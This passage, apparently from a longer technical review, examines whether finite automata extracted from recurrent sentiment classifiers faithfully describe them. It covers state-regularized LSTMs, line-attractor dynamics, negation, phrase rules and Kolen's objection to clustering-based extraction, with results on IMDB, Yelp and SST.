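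These GRUs mixed their centroids at a temperature of 1, so the second theorem did not strictly apply. They still behaved almost like deterministic automata because one centroid usually received nearly all the probability. Training can produce this effect by making the scores larger, since multiplying every score by ten is the same as dividing the temperature by ten.

Discrete states can also appear without centroids. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) added noise to the networks' recurrent units during training, and their hidden states formed compact clusters with deterministic transitions between them. In both cases the training data came from a rule that a small automaton can follow exactly, which may not be true of film reviews.

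### What discrete states cost on IMDB

For IMDB, Wang and colleagues trained state-regularized LSTMs with 256 hidden units on all the labelled training reviews and tested them on the full test set. Some of the LSTMs had peephole connections, which feed the cell state directly into the gates.

| Network | Centroids | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | none | 10.1% |
| LSTM with peepholes | none | 10.3% |
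| State-regularized LSTM, mixed | 10 | 9.4% |
| State-regularized LSTM with peepholes, mixed | 10 | 9.2% |
| State-regularized LSTM with peepholes, mixed | 50 | 9.8% |
| State-regularized LSTM with peepholes, Gumbel softmax | 10 | 11.0% |
| State-regularized LSTM with peepholes, near-discrete | 10 | 11.1% |

The mixed variant with ten centroids misclassifies about 225 fewer reviews than the plain LSTM. The near-discrete variant misclassifies 475 more than the mixed one, and 200 more than the LSTM with peepholes but no centroids. Mixing therefore seems to improve accuracy slightly, while moving to a single centroid lowers it by one or two percentage points.

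With 25,000 test reviews, the standard error of a difference between two of these networks is about 0.3 percentage points, or less if they tend to make the same mistakes. The larger gaps are therefore probably not due to chance in which reviews were chosen for the test set. But the papers give only one error per network, so we can't tell how much the errors would vary with different random starting weights. Wang and Niepert also list no validation set for IMDB. If they used the test reviews to choose the number of centroids or when to stop training, the lowest errors slightly underestimate the error on new reviews.

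The loss of accuracy was larger on a task where the network reads images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. With 100 centroids, the mixed variant had an error of 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for the near-discrete variant and 6.7% for the Gumbel softmax.

Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration with Finite-State Probabilistic RNNs*, had already found that averaging the centroids worked better than moving to one of them. Their network adds random noise at every step and learns its own temperature. How much its predictions vary over several runs on the same text indicates how uncertain they are. In one example, a negative sentence, the prediction leans towards "negative" after the first few words but becomes confident only at the word "mess".

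State regularization may also help with reviews longer than those in training. Wang and Niepert trained networks on reviews cut to ten words and tested them on longer ones. When the test length rose from 100 to 200 words, the plain LSTM's error rose from 30.0% to 33.2%, while that of the state-regularized LSTM with peepholes rose only from 26.0% to 26.2%. The state-regularized network took about 16% longer than the plain LSTM for each pass through the training data.

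### Why the theorems do not cover the best classifier

The network with the 9.2% error mixes its centroids at a temperature of 1, so it can be in infinitely many hidden states. It is also an LSTM, with a cell state of 256 numbers, so it can reach the same mixture of centroids on two reviews and still respond differently to the next word.

The near-discrete LSTM removes most of the mixing but keeps the cell state. A choice among ten centroids can hold at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so anything else the network stores about a review has to be in the cell state.

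After the last word, the network reads an end marker and performs one more step without the softmax and the centroids, so the label does not come directly from a centroid either. Wang and colleagues added this step so that the classifier could use both the hidden state and the cell state. In a GRU with discrete states, the step would be harmless, because the final centroid would still determine the label. In an LSTM, the step allows two reviews that end at the same centroid to receive different labels, so it isn't possible to mark each centroid as accepting or rejecting.

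Wang and colleagues also trained state-regularized networks without a cell state. They report test errors of 13.6% for a GRU and 31.9% for a simple RNN. These results are apparently for IMDB, since both networks failed to learn the digit task. Both presumably used the default mixed variant.

| Network | Test error | Carries only the hidden state | Moves to a single centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with peepholes, mixed | 9.2% | no | no |
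| LSTM with peepholes, near-discrete | 11.1% | no | almost |
| GRU, probably mixed | 13.6% | yes | no |

None of the three meets both conditions. A GRU with discrete states would, but neither paper gives an IMDB result for one. The 13.6% is also hard to interpret, because there is no result for an ordinary GRU to compare it with. Most of the extra errors could come from the lack of a cell state or from the centroids.

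### What the readable states may omit

Wang and colleagues intended the centroids to push memory out of the hidden state and into the cell state. Their clearest evidence comes from the balanced-parentheses task, where a state-regularized LSTM with peepholes used two hidden states, one for accepting and one for rejecting, and kept the number of open parentheses in its cell state. After training on strings nested at most five deep, it misclassified 2% of strings nested twenty deep, compared with 54% for the ordinary LSTM.

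An automaton drawn from those two hidden states would show whether the string was acceptable so far, but it would omit the count that determines the answer. A review classifier could likewise keep a running total of praise and blame while its centroids reflect only the latest opinion word. There is no direct evidence that the IMDB networks do this, but their centroids alone could not rule it out.

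One of Wang and Niepert's experiments suggests that the cell state matters for classifying reviews. They trained a two-layer state-regularized LSTM on IMDB and gave the classifier either the last hidden state or the last cell state. The error was lower with the cell state, which the centroids do not restrict.

The two papers print extracted automata only for the Tomita grammars. For IMDB, they list the words that lead to each centroid, with no fidelity score to show how much is missing.

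### The words that lead to each centroid

To make these lists, Wang and Niepert fed the test reviews to a trained network and calculated each word's average probability of leading to each centroid. The table sorts the top four words for each of four centroids by how well they seem to fit together. Their averages are at least 0.99 for centroids 2 to 4, and between 0.85 and 0.97 for centroid 1.

| Centroid | Words that fit together | Less obvious words |
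|---|---|---|
| 1 | even, but | college, hadn |
| 2 | never, not | italian, or |
| 3 | realistic, loved, definitely | 8 |
| 4 | worst, terrible, poorly, no | – |

This network had five centroids, according to the 2022 paper, but the table omits the fifth. The IMDB results give no error rate for a five-centroid network, so its accuracy is unknown. The 9.2% error rate is for a different network.

Wang and colleagues labelled centroid 3 positive and centroid 4 negative by giving each centroid to the network's classifier, much as Hou and Zhou did with their cluster centres. This is a slightly odd use of the classifier, which normally receives the output of the extra step rather than a centroid.

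The "8" is probably a rating, because reviewers often write their score out of 10 in the text. "Hadn" is presumably the first part of "hadn't", split at the apostrophe. "Italian" and "college" are harder to explain, though their averages may come from only a few occurrences.

"Not" and "never" both lead to centroid 2, which could serve as the extra state that an automaton needs to read "not wonderful" correctly. Telling whether the network uses centroid 2 for negation would require the transitions out of it, such as where "loved" leads after "never", and the table does not show these. An average of 1.0 for "terrible" shows that the word nearly always leads to the negative centroid, but phrases like "not terrible" may be too rare to affect the average.

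Wang and Niepert also list words for all the centroids of a network with ten, the same number as the best classifier.

| Centroid | Top three words and average probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0 | piece (0.47), instead (0.45), slow (0.45) |
| 1 | told (0.75), mr. (0.65), their (0.62) |
| 2 | just (0.94), absolutely (0.78), extremely (0.71) |
| 3 | worst (1.0), bad (1.0), pointless (1.0) |
| 4 | jean (0.45), bug (0.41), mind (0.40) |
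| 5 | not (1.0), never (1.0), might (0.98) |
| 6 | against (0.40), david (0.38), to (0.38) |
| 7 | simply (0.96), totally (0.81), c (0.70) |
| 8 | 10 (0.99), best (0.99), loved (0.99) |
| 9 | you (0.80), strong (0.74), magnificent (0.73) |

The clear classes reappear, with blame at centroid 3, praise at centroid 8 and negation at centroid 5. The agreement is better than it was for Hou and Zhou's automata. Centroids 2 and 7 also include words that strengthen whatever comes next, such as "extremely" and "totally".

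No word leads to centroid 0, 4 or 6 with an average probability above one half, so these centroids probably appear mainly in mixtures with others. If so, the hidden state is close to a single centroid after "worst" or "loved" but lies between several after many ordinary words, and an automaton with ten states would describe it poorly in those cases.

### Explaining a single review

Wang and colleagues explain individual predictions by highlighting words in the review. They highlight a word more strongly the more likely it is to move the network to the centroid that matches the prediction. In a short negative review, the representative words are "no", "stupid", "worse" and "skip". In a positive review by someone who laughed and cried at the film, they include "great" and "laughed".

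Wang and colleagues apply the same method to phrases by averaging the probabilities over several neighbouring words. They pick the phrases with the highest averages from 1,000 random reviews. The negative ones include "worst movie" and "not a decent performance", and the second suggests that "decent" does not cancel the effect of "not". Other phrases are scores, such as "10 / 10", which nearly reveal the label.

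Such highlights are easy to read, but they show where each word moves the hidden state, not how much it contributes to the label. If the four words in the negative review each set a discrete automaton's state to negative, "skip" alone would determine the label, yet all four would be highlighted. In an LSTM, the other three could still affect the label through the cell state, which the highlights do not show.

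### Vector-quantised networks

A vector-quantised recurrent network also has a list of learned vectors, called a codebook. After each word, it replaces the hidden state with the nearest vector in the codebook, so the state is discrete during training as well as afterwards. Benazha, in *Interpretable RNN*, a set of slides, gives the extra training loss as

L = ‖sg[x] − e‖² + ‖x − sg[e]‖²

where x is the hidden state, e is the nearest codebook vector, and sg ("stop gradient") tells the training algorithm to treat what is inside the brackets as fixed. The first term moves the codebook vector towards the hidden state, and the second moves the hidden state towards the codebook vector.

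If the network passes only the codebook vector from one word to the next, it is a DFA with one state per vector. The reasoning is the same as for state-regularized networks at a temperature near zero, except that it doesn't depend on a temperature approaching a limit. Benazha's formal definition counts every state as accepting, so the automaton would accept every text. In practice, he runs the network's classifier on each codebook vector to get a confidence score for that state. A reader can then follow how the confidence changes from word to word.

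Benazha expects the complete automaton to be huge, so he or she considers single predictions easier to interpret than the whole network. A short codebook doesn't avoid the problem of size, because it doesn't reduce the vocabulary. The slides give no accuracy figures, so a vector-quantised classifier can't be compared with the near-discrete LSTM, which has an error of 11.1%.

*Vector-Quantized Autoregressive Predictive Coding* (2020) adds vector quantisation to a three-layer GRU that learns to predict upcoming sound in speech. Quantising any one layer made the predictions worse on the training data. But quantising the third layer lowered the error of a simple classifier, which used the network's output to identify speech sounds, from 33.3% to 30.5%. Networks with several quantised layers had trouble fitting the training data at all. The quantisation comes after a layer, so the GRU probably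 still passes unquantised hidden states from one moment to the next, in which case it is not a small automaton either.

*DeepDFA* trains a relaxed version of the automaton itself, with probabilities in place of fixed transitions, so that a DFA can be read off after training. It is accurate and tolerates errors in both the symbols and the labels of its training data, which would be useful for reviews. However, its validation experiments use regular languages, for which a correct automaton exists.

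## What does a small automaton leave out of a long review?

The methods described so far all summarise a network with a limited number of separate states. In 2019, researchers at Google and Stanford described the same kind of sentiment classifier using a line instead. The network's state moves back and forth along this line as it reads, and its position records how favourable the review has been so far. A line has infinitely many positions, so a small automaton can only approximate it, and the approximation tends to get worse as reviews get longer and more mixed.

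### A line instead of a few states

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four types of network on three datasets and analysed the best network of each type on each dataset, twelve in all. The networks were LSTMs, GRUs, simple RNNs and update-gate RNNs, which have one gate. The datasets were 500,000 Yelp user reviews, IMDB, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which has 11,855 sentences from film reviews.

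They first looked for fixed points, which are hidden states that stay the same when the network's next input is a vector of zeros, close to the average of all the word vectors. They found about 500 approximate fixed points per network, spread along a curve from negative to positive. This curve is a line attractor, meaning that nearby hidden states move onto it within a few steps and then hardly move until the next informative word. A two-state automaton might describe a network well if the network had just two fixed points, one for each label.

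To see how words move the hidden state, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used linearisation, which replaces the network's complicated update with a simple one that is accurate near a fixed point:

Δh_t = J_rec Δh_{t−1} + J_inp x_t

Here Δh is the distance and direction of the hidden state from the fixed point, and x_t is the vector of the new word. The matrix J_inp turns x_t into a change in the hidden state, and J_rec determines how much of the earlier changes remains. In this simplified system, the changes from different words add up.

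Each push fades at a rate that depends on its direction. If a push shrinks by a factor λ at every word, its time constant is τ = |1 / ln|λ||, the number of words after which about 37% of the push remains. For the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest-fading direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so a push from the first word would keep 84% of its size to the end in the slowest-fading direction and 17% in the next two.

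The slowest direction runs along the line. Positive words push the hidden state towards one end of the line and negative words push it towards the other, while neutral words have much less effect. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that, in nearly all cases, the network is essentially counting positive and negative words.

Their accuracy figures fit this conclusion, especially on IMDB, where a bag-of-words classifier did better than all four networks. Such a classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order.

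| Dataset | Bag of words | Simple RNN | Update-gate RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.53% | 87.08% | 87.96% | 86.86% | 86.93% |
| SST | 79.74% | 78.09% | 77.74% | 80.25% | 80.09% |
| Yelp | 93.37% | 92.96% | 95.67% | 95.84% | 95.05% |

The linearised system is itself an approximation. It predicts the next hidden state with an error of around 10%, and the errors build up over a review until it is much less accurate than the LSTM. One of the twelve networks, the simple RNN trained on Yelp, also had an unstable oscillation. The line is therefore good evidence of how these networks store sentiment, but it does not replace them.

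Two later papers, *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), extend the same account to networks that classify sentences by what the user wants.

### Cutting the line into states

If hidden states lie along a line, k-means with k clusters divides the line into k segments, even though there may be no natural gaps between the states.

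Suppose the line runs from −1 to 1, the hidden states are spread evenly along it, and "slow" moves the network 0.1 towards the negative end. Grouping the states into two clusters splits the line at zero. "Slow" then moves the network from the positive half to the negative half only if it starts between 0 and 0.1, which is 10% of the positive half. LISOR keeps only the most frequent transition, so "slow" has no effect in its automaton. Ten uses of "slow" would take the network out of the positive half from any starting point in it, but the automaton would stay in the same state.

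Keeping the transition probabilities helps only partly. If each "slow" moves the automaton from the positive state to the negative state with probability 0.1, there is still a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that it is in the positive state after ten uses of the word.

Under LISOR's rule, "slow" would change the automaton's state only if the line were divided into at least 11 segments, because only then would the word move the network across a boundary more than half the time. The automaton would then move a whole segment, or 0.18 on the line's scale, nearly twice as far as the network moves.

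The number of states is easier to calculate for a running total that goes up by one for each word of praise and down by one for each word of blame, with a positive verdict if it ends above zero. An automaton that keeps the total between −m and m needs 2m + 1 states, one for each whole number in that range. No two of these states can be merged, because enough further praise or blame will bring the higher total to exactly 1 and leave the lower one at zero or below, so the verdicts will differ. For example, after two more words of blame, totals of 1 and 3 become −1 and 1.

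The cap at m changes the verdict only if the total goes past the cap and later comes back across zero, which takes at least 2m + 1 opinion words. A counter with 2m + 1 states therefore gives the correct verdict on every review with up to 2m opinion words. If one word in ten expresses an opinion, a 240-word review has 24 opinion words, so 25 states are enough. No finite number of states is enough for reviews of unlimited length.

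### One long review, three machines

The table shows how three machines would process an invented 250-word review with ten opinion words, six of praise and four of blame. The two-state machine follows the latest opinion word, and the seven-state counter keeps its total between −3 and 3.

| Part of the review | Opinion words | Two-state machine | Seven-state counter | Exact total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
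| Opening scenes | gorgeous, witty, moving | positive | 3 | 3 |
| Cast and music | charming, superb | positive | 3 | 5 |
| Pace | slow | negative | 2 | 4 |
| Subplot | dull, predictable | negative | 0 | 2 |
| Ending | clumsy | negative | −1 | 1 |
| Last sentence | lovely | positive | 0 | 2 |
| **Verdict** | | **positive** | **negative** | **positive** |

The seven-state counter gives the wrong verdict because it was already at its limit when it read "charming" and "superb" and could not add a point for either. The two-state machine gives the same verdict as the exact total only because the review happens to end with a compliment. If the review had ended with "clumsy", both automata would have been wrong.

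The seven-state counter is still much better overall. Six words of praise and four of blame can occur in 210 orders, all with an exact total of 2. The seven-state counter gives a positive verdict for 200 of them (95%), and the two-state machine for 126 (60%). A counter with 11 states would be right for all 210.

### Strength of evidence

If opinion words set the state of a two-state automaton, "mediocre" reverses the effect of "superb" as completely as "horrible" does. A network whose hidden state moves along a line can take a small step for "mediocre" and a large one for "horrible".

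An automaton with more states can capture this. If opinion words are worth one or two points, the automaton needs up to 49 states for a review with 24 of them. If the weights have one decimal place, so that a word can be worth 1.3 or 0.4 points, it needs up to 481.

A 481-state diagram would be unreadable, but this machine has a much shorter description because each word needs only one weight, which applies in every state. A 5,000-word vocabulary therefore needs 5,000 numbers, while a two-state automaton with the same vocabulary has 10,000 transitions. The number of states is thus a poor guide to readability when the states follow a regular pattern. The 1,505-state automaton extracted from an IMDB network has no such short description.

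But extraction probably wouldn't reveal the pattern, because LISOR estimates a word's transition from each state separately, without checking whether the word has the same step size in all of them.

In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that networks choosing among N unordered topics usually keep track of N − 1 numbers, because only the relative evidence matters. With two labels, this gives the single number of the line attractor. Networks that predicted one to five stars for Yelp reviews used two numbers, even though star ratings run in order from bad to good.

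These two numbers correspond roughly to sentiment and intensity. "Horrible" therefore has a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counts as evidence for a middling rating. An automaton that divided each number into 25 levels would need 625 states. Aitken and colleagues also found that strong regularisation, which keeps a network's weights small during training, can reduce how many numbers the network tracks, so the number of states a good summary needs depends on the training as well as the task.

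### Negation and its reach

A plain running total reads "not wonderful" as praise, and two states are too few to handle the phrase properly either.

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied how networks solve this problem. They first trained a GRU to keep a running total of the points in an artificial language. The language had words worth −2 to 2 points, a word like "extremely" that doubled the value of the next word, and a word like "not" that reversed the sign of the next four.

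The GRU again represented the total as a position along a line, but the two modifiers, "extremely" and "not", moved its hidden state off the line, which changed how the next opinion word affected the total. After "not", for example, "good" moved the state in the negative direction. The state stayed off the line for one word after "extremely" and four after "not", which matched the rules of the language.

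They then looked for modifiers in a GRU trained on real Yelp reviews. They measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the next word. The words with large effects included "not", "never" and "definitely", but also "two" and "poisoning". Two directions, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words, accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the sideways movement.

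The time constants suggest a shorter reach than the "tens of tokens" in Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's interpretation. In "not, in any way that matters to me, wonderful", seven words separate "not" from "wonderful". After those seven words, about 7% of the movement in the faster direction remains, and 20% in the slower one. After ten words, less than 10% remains in either direction.

Removing the two directions from the hidden state after every word stopped the GRU from responding properly to modifiers, but it still added up praise and blame. This shows that the two directions contribute to the GRU's output, which a plot of the hidden states could not have shown.

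An automaton can reproduce the artificial language's "not" by recording how many of the next four words it still has to reverse. That number ranges from 0 to 4, so a seven-state counter grows to as many as 35 states. Recording whether "extremely" applies to the next word doubles that maximum to 70. The additions take only two sentences to describe, but they make a diagram much harder to follow. They would also only approximate the Yelp network, where the effect of "not" fades gradually instead of stopping after four words.

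### Word order

In a two-state automaton without swaps, the last opinion word determines the classification. In the networks that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied, order matters among nearby words but very little among distant passages.

When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of each Yelp review, the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, to about the level of a bag-of-words classifier. The simple RNN had no comparable drop, since it responded little to modifiers even when the words were in order.

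Position in the review has a small effect too. The GRU's initial hidden state acts like the word "extremely", so it gives opening words extra weight. The last words also count for more, because each opinion word has a temporary effect on the output that fades over about 50 words. Test accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points without the extra weight on the opening and by 0.05 without the extra weight on the ending. An automaton that relies entirely on the last opinion word therefore greatly exaggerates a small effect.

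A bag-of-words model can take account of the order of nearby words without an automaton. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 400 modifiers, whose effects fade over the following words, and extra weights for the start and end of a review. This raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%.

On IMDB, the same additions raised accuracy from 89.47% to 90.75%, which is higher than the GRU's 89.63% but lower than the LSTM's 91.59%. The IMDB networks are more accurate in this paper than in the 2019 one, and neither paper explains why. In both papers, though, the GRU is little or no more accurate than a bag of words on film reviews, so its treatment of word order may matter less there than on Yelp.

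An automaton could store the latest modifier, but allowing for 400 modifiers would multiply its number of states by 401. A counter with 25 states would grow to 10,025, and tracking how far each modifier's effect had faded would require still more.

### Length

A longer review gives a running total more evidence, but a two-state machine still uses only the last opinion word. Suppose each opinion word in a favourable review is praise with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The two-state machine gives the right verdict 60% of the time, however long the review is. An exact total is right 68% of the time with five opinion words, 85% with 25 and about 98% with 101.

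A capped counter improves at first as reviews get longer, then levels off. With seven states, it settles at about 75%, because a few complaints in a row can always bring it back to zero. With 25 states, it settles at about 99%. In this simple case, adding states can therefore almost eliminate the problem of length, and the machine stays nearly as readable if the reader knows it is a counter.

The network's own memory is imperfect. If its slowest direction has a time constant of 1,000 words, an opinion at the start of a 250-word review has about 78% of its original effect by the end, compared with 100% in an exact total.

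### Is a coarse summary enough?

One defence of small automata is that the classifier has only two outputs, so two states are enough to record its output after the last word. This defence holds for Dong and colleagues' five-state automaton, which receives the final cluster directly from the network.

The reply is weaker for an automaton that reads words, because the automaton also has to predict how the next word will change the label. If the network's score is just above zero, one complaint may change the label to negative. If the score is near the positive end of its range, it may take ten. A two-state automaton represents both cases with the same state.

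Film reviews may be one-sided enough that the words a small automaton ignores matter less than they seem to. If opinion words come in random order, the probability that the last one agrees with a review's overall verdict equals the average share of opinion words that support the verdict. Suppose the networks simply counted opinion words, and three-quarters of those words supported the verdict. A machine that followed only the last opinion word would then match the 75% fidelity of Hou and Zhou's MGU automata. IMDB excludes lukewarm reviews, which makes such one-sidedness more likely, and the machine's fidelity would be higher still if reviewers saved their verdict for the end.

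A two-state automaton would be a reasonable quick guide to the verdict on a one-sided review, but a poor guide to a mixed one, where a reader is most likely to want an explanation. A list of word weights would be at least as easy to read, and it would represent a running total without a cap.

### Rules made of phrases

Another way to simplify a network is to ignore its states and look for phrases that consistently affect its output. *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) does this for LSTMs trained on Yelp and SST. A phrase such as "not worth the money" can capture negation without any extra states.

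They start by splitting the LSTM's score for each label into factors, one for each word, that multiply to give the score. A factor above 1 means that the word raised the score. In the better of two versions they tried on Yelp, each factor takes account of how much of the word's effect on the cell state the LSTM later discards. They then collect runs of consecutive words with factors above 1.1 and calculate how strongly each phrase favours a positive verdict:

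S(phrase) = average product of the words' factors for "positive" / average product of the words' factors for "negative"

The averages are over every occurrence of the phrase. A phrase with a value far above 1 is a strong sign of a positive review, and one with a value close to 0 is a strong sign of a negative review. Murdoch and Szlam rank the phrases by strength, and their classifier returns the label of the highest-ranked phrase that occurs in the text.

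The phrase rules classify a review by its strongest opinion, while the two-state automaton uses the last opinion and the running total adds up all of them. For the mixed review in the table, the rules would output "positive" if "superb" ranked highest and "negative" if "dull" did, wherever the words appeared.

*Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing* (Murdoch, 2019) gives the accuracies of the LSTMs and three sets of rules. The first two use the factors described above, but only one of them allows for what the LSTM later discards. The third uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector.

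| Model | Yelp | SST |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| Rules that allow for discarded information | 86.5% | 76.2% |
| Rules that do not | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0% | 68.0% |

Allowing for discarded information is 1.2 percentage points worse on SST than not doing so, although Murdoch and Szlam say it always does at least as well. The best rules on SST score about five points below an earlier naive Bayes classifier, which combines evidence from individual words and scores 82.6%. Relying on the strongest phrase therefore seems to lose more than ignoring word order does.

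The rules can misclassify a review because they match phrases without considering the surrounding context. They labelled one negative review positive because it contained "witty dialogue", although the reviewer was complaining about how the film treated that dialogue. They labelled a positive review negative because of the word "mess", but the reviewer had called the film a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess". The LSTM classified both correctly. A running total might also have classified the second correctly, since it would have counted the three words of praise.

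Neither text reports how often the rules and the LSTM agree, but their accuracies limit the possible range. The better rules must agree with the LSTM on between 81.8% and 91.2% of reviews on Yelp, and between 63.5% and 88.9% of examples on SST. Even at the upper limits, the rules label about one example in ten differently from the LSTM they are supposed to explain.

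## How can one test whether the extracted rules are the network's own?

High fidelity does not show whether an automaton's rules describe the network or only film reviews in general. A better test is to change a review, or the network's hidden state partway through one, and check whether the network responds as the automaton predicts. Neither Hou and Zhou nor Dong and colleagues report such a test.

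### Faithful or merely plausible?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model works. An explanation can be either without being the other. Their example is a program that learns from human-written explanations and then writes one for each prediction. Its explanations will probably sound sensible, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model works.

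Readers find a list of positive words such as "wonderful", "excellent" and "flawless" plausible because they know English, whether the list comes from a dictionary, the reviewers' labels or the network. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could judge it would already understand the model. They also advise against using correct labels, since an explanation should cover the model's mistakes too.

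Hou and Zhou compare two automata with English usage by sorting their words into positive and negative ones. The words that don't fit English usage may be more useful for testing whether the automata are faithful to the network. For example, "convicted" moves one automaton from negative to positive. If inserting "convicted" into new reviews also raises the network's probability of "positive", the automaton has revealed something about the network that a dictionary couldn't. Otherwise, the rule is probably an accident of the 200 reviews.

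### How much agreement proves nothing?

Suppose someone compiles a list of opinion words without ever seeing the network, and the list labels 75% of reviews correctly. The network labels 82% correctly. With two labels, the list and the network agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on

0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.615 + 0.045 = 0.66

or 66% of reviews. This assumes that half the reviews are positive and that each classifier is equally accurate on both halves. If both lean towards "positive", they agree more often. A list that is right on 90% of positive and 60% of negative reviews would agree 70% of the time with a network that is right on 95% and 69%, although the overall accuracies are still 75% and 82%.

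In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because sarcastic or mixed reviews are hard for any simple classifier. If the error rates are e₁ and e₂, and both classifiers are wrong on a share s of all reviews, then

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2s

The table applies this formula to the same list and network.

| Share of the network's errors that the list also makes | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 57% |
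| 25% (independent errors) | 66% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 93% |

Hou and Zhou's MGU automata agreed with the networks they were extracted from on about 75% of reviews. The published averages imply that the automata were also wrong on about 63% of the reviews that the networks misclassified, compared with 30% if the errors were independent. Some or all of this overlap could be due to reviews that are hard to classify.

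A more accurate word list could match the automata's fidelity even if its errors were independent of the network's. The bag-of-words classifier that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on IMDB was 88.5% accurate. With independent errors, it would agree with a network that is 81.8% accurate, like the MGUs, on 74.5% of reviews, which is close to the automata's fidelity of 74.9%. The classifier was probably trained on many more reviews than Hou and Zhou's networks were, but it used no information from those networks.

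The missing control is an automaton or word list fitted only to the reviewers' labels. It should use the same reviews as the extracted automaton, have the same number of states and be about equally accurate, since a more accurate control would agree with a good network more often. The extracted automaton's fidelity is evidence that its rules are the network's own only to the extent that it exceeds the control's. The reviews that the network misclassifies are the most useful for this comparison, because an automaton that describes the network should make the same mistakes, while a control fitted to the labels would not be expected to.

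By this reasoning, Hou and Zhou's least accurate networks may provide their best evidence that the extracted rules are the networks' own. The simple RNNs were right on only 65% of reviews and their automata on 60%, so independent errors would give 53% agreement. They actually agreed on 73%, which is 20 percentage points higher, compared with a gap of 12 for the MGUs. A poor network probably makes systematic errors, and the automata seem to have reproduced some of them. Both may also have simply favoured the same label, which separate figures for positive and negative reviews would show.

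### From the same labels to the same reasoning

Hou and Zhou conclude from their fidelity scores that the automaton "reflects the decision process of RNN". Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this kind of inference assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A running total of praise and blame is a counterexample, because it gives the same labels as the two-state automaton on every review with one opinion word. Comparing predictions can therefore show that an explanation is wrong but not that it is right.

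Under a strict standard, a single disagreement with the network would make an automaton unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this standard unproductive because every explanation is an approximation that must fail somewhere. They call instead for degrees of faithfulness, which could differ between tasks or kinds of input. For a review classifier, one could at least report fidelity separately for one-sided and mixed reviews. If the two kinds were equally common, an overall fidelity of 75% could be the average of 95% on one-sided reviews and a rate hardly better than guessing, 55%, on mixed ones.

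### Kolen's objection

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* raises a more basic objection to automaton extraction. Two states of an automaton are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Clustering groups hidden states that are close together, whether or not they meet this condition.

To show how nearby states can separate, Kolen built a network with three state units and started it from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. After ten steps, all the points still gave the same output. By step 17 they lay on both sides of the output boundary, and by step 50 they had spread across the network's whole range. Smaller clusters would only delay the separation.

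Sentiment classifiers probably don't behave this badly, because most of the ones Maheswaranathan and colleagues examined have a stable line of hidden states. But two hidden states that stay the same distance apart on the line can still get different labels, because a later complaint can move one past zero and leave the other on the positive side.

Kolen's second argument is that the "researcher's bias" determines whether a system seems equivalent to a finite automaton. For example, an observer might note at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. The notes consist of runs of r's followed by runs of l's of almost the same length. Describing the notes for every possible speed requires a grammar that can match the lengths of two runs, which no finite automaton can do for runs of unlimited length. If the observer of the same wheel divides the circle into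 three regions instead of two, the description needs an even more powerful kind of grammar. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, add that changing the method or granularity of observation can also change the number of apparent states.

Similarly, for the same GRU trained on IMDB reviews, Dong and colleagues extracted an automaton with 5 states using two clusters and one with 1,505 states using ten. The number of states therefore depends on the number of clusters as well as on the GRU.

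Kolen allows one exception. If an engineer trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network, it doesn't matter how the network worked. The exception would cover Hou and Zhou's suggestion that automata could replace networks in applications that require trust, but not their use of automata to explain networks.

### The replies to Kolen

Wang and colleagues replied that the starting point hardly matters, based on 130 extractions for each Tomita grammar. They trained ten networks per grammar from random initial hidden states and extracted one automaton from each network for every cluster count from 3 to 15. On average, 75% of the automata were completely accurate on the test strings, with the share ranging from 50% for the hardest grammar to 100% for the easiest. Many of the failures came from using too few clusters.

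This is good evidence that extraction is reliable on those grammars, but it only partly answers Kolen's concern. He was concerned with nearby hidden states inside one trained network, whereas Wang and colleagues varied the state from which each network began training. Researchers also can't count successes the same way on reviews, because there may be no correct automaton for them.

Casey (1996) gives a theoretical reply in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*. As *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains, a network that robustly performs the computation of a DFA must divide its hidden states into separate regions, so extraction will find the DFA if the resolution is fine enough. Maass and Orponen also prove, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce discrete-time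 analog systems to the power of finite automata. But neither result shows that a review classifier needs only a few states.

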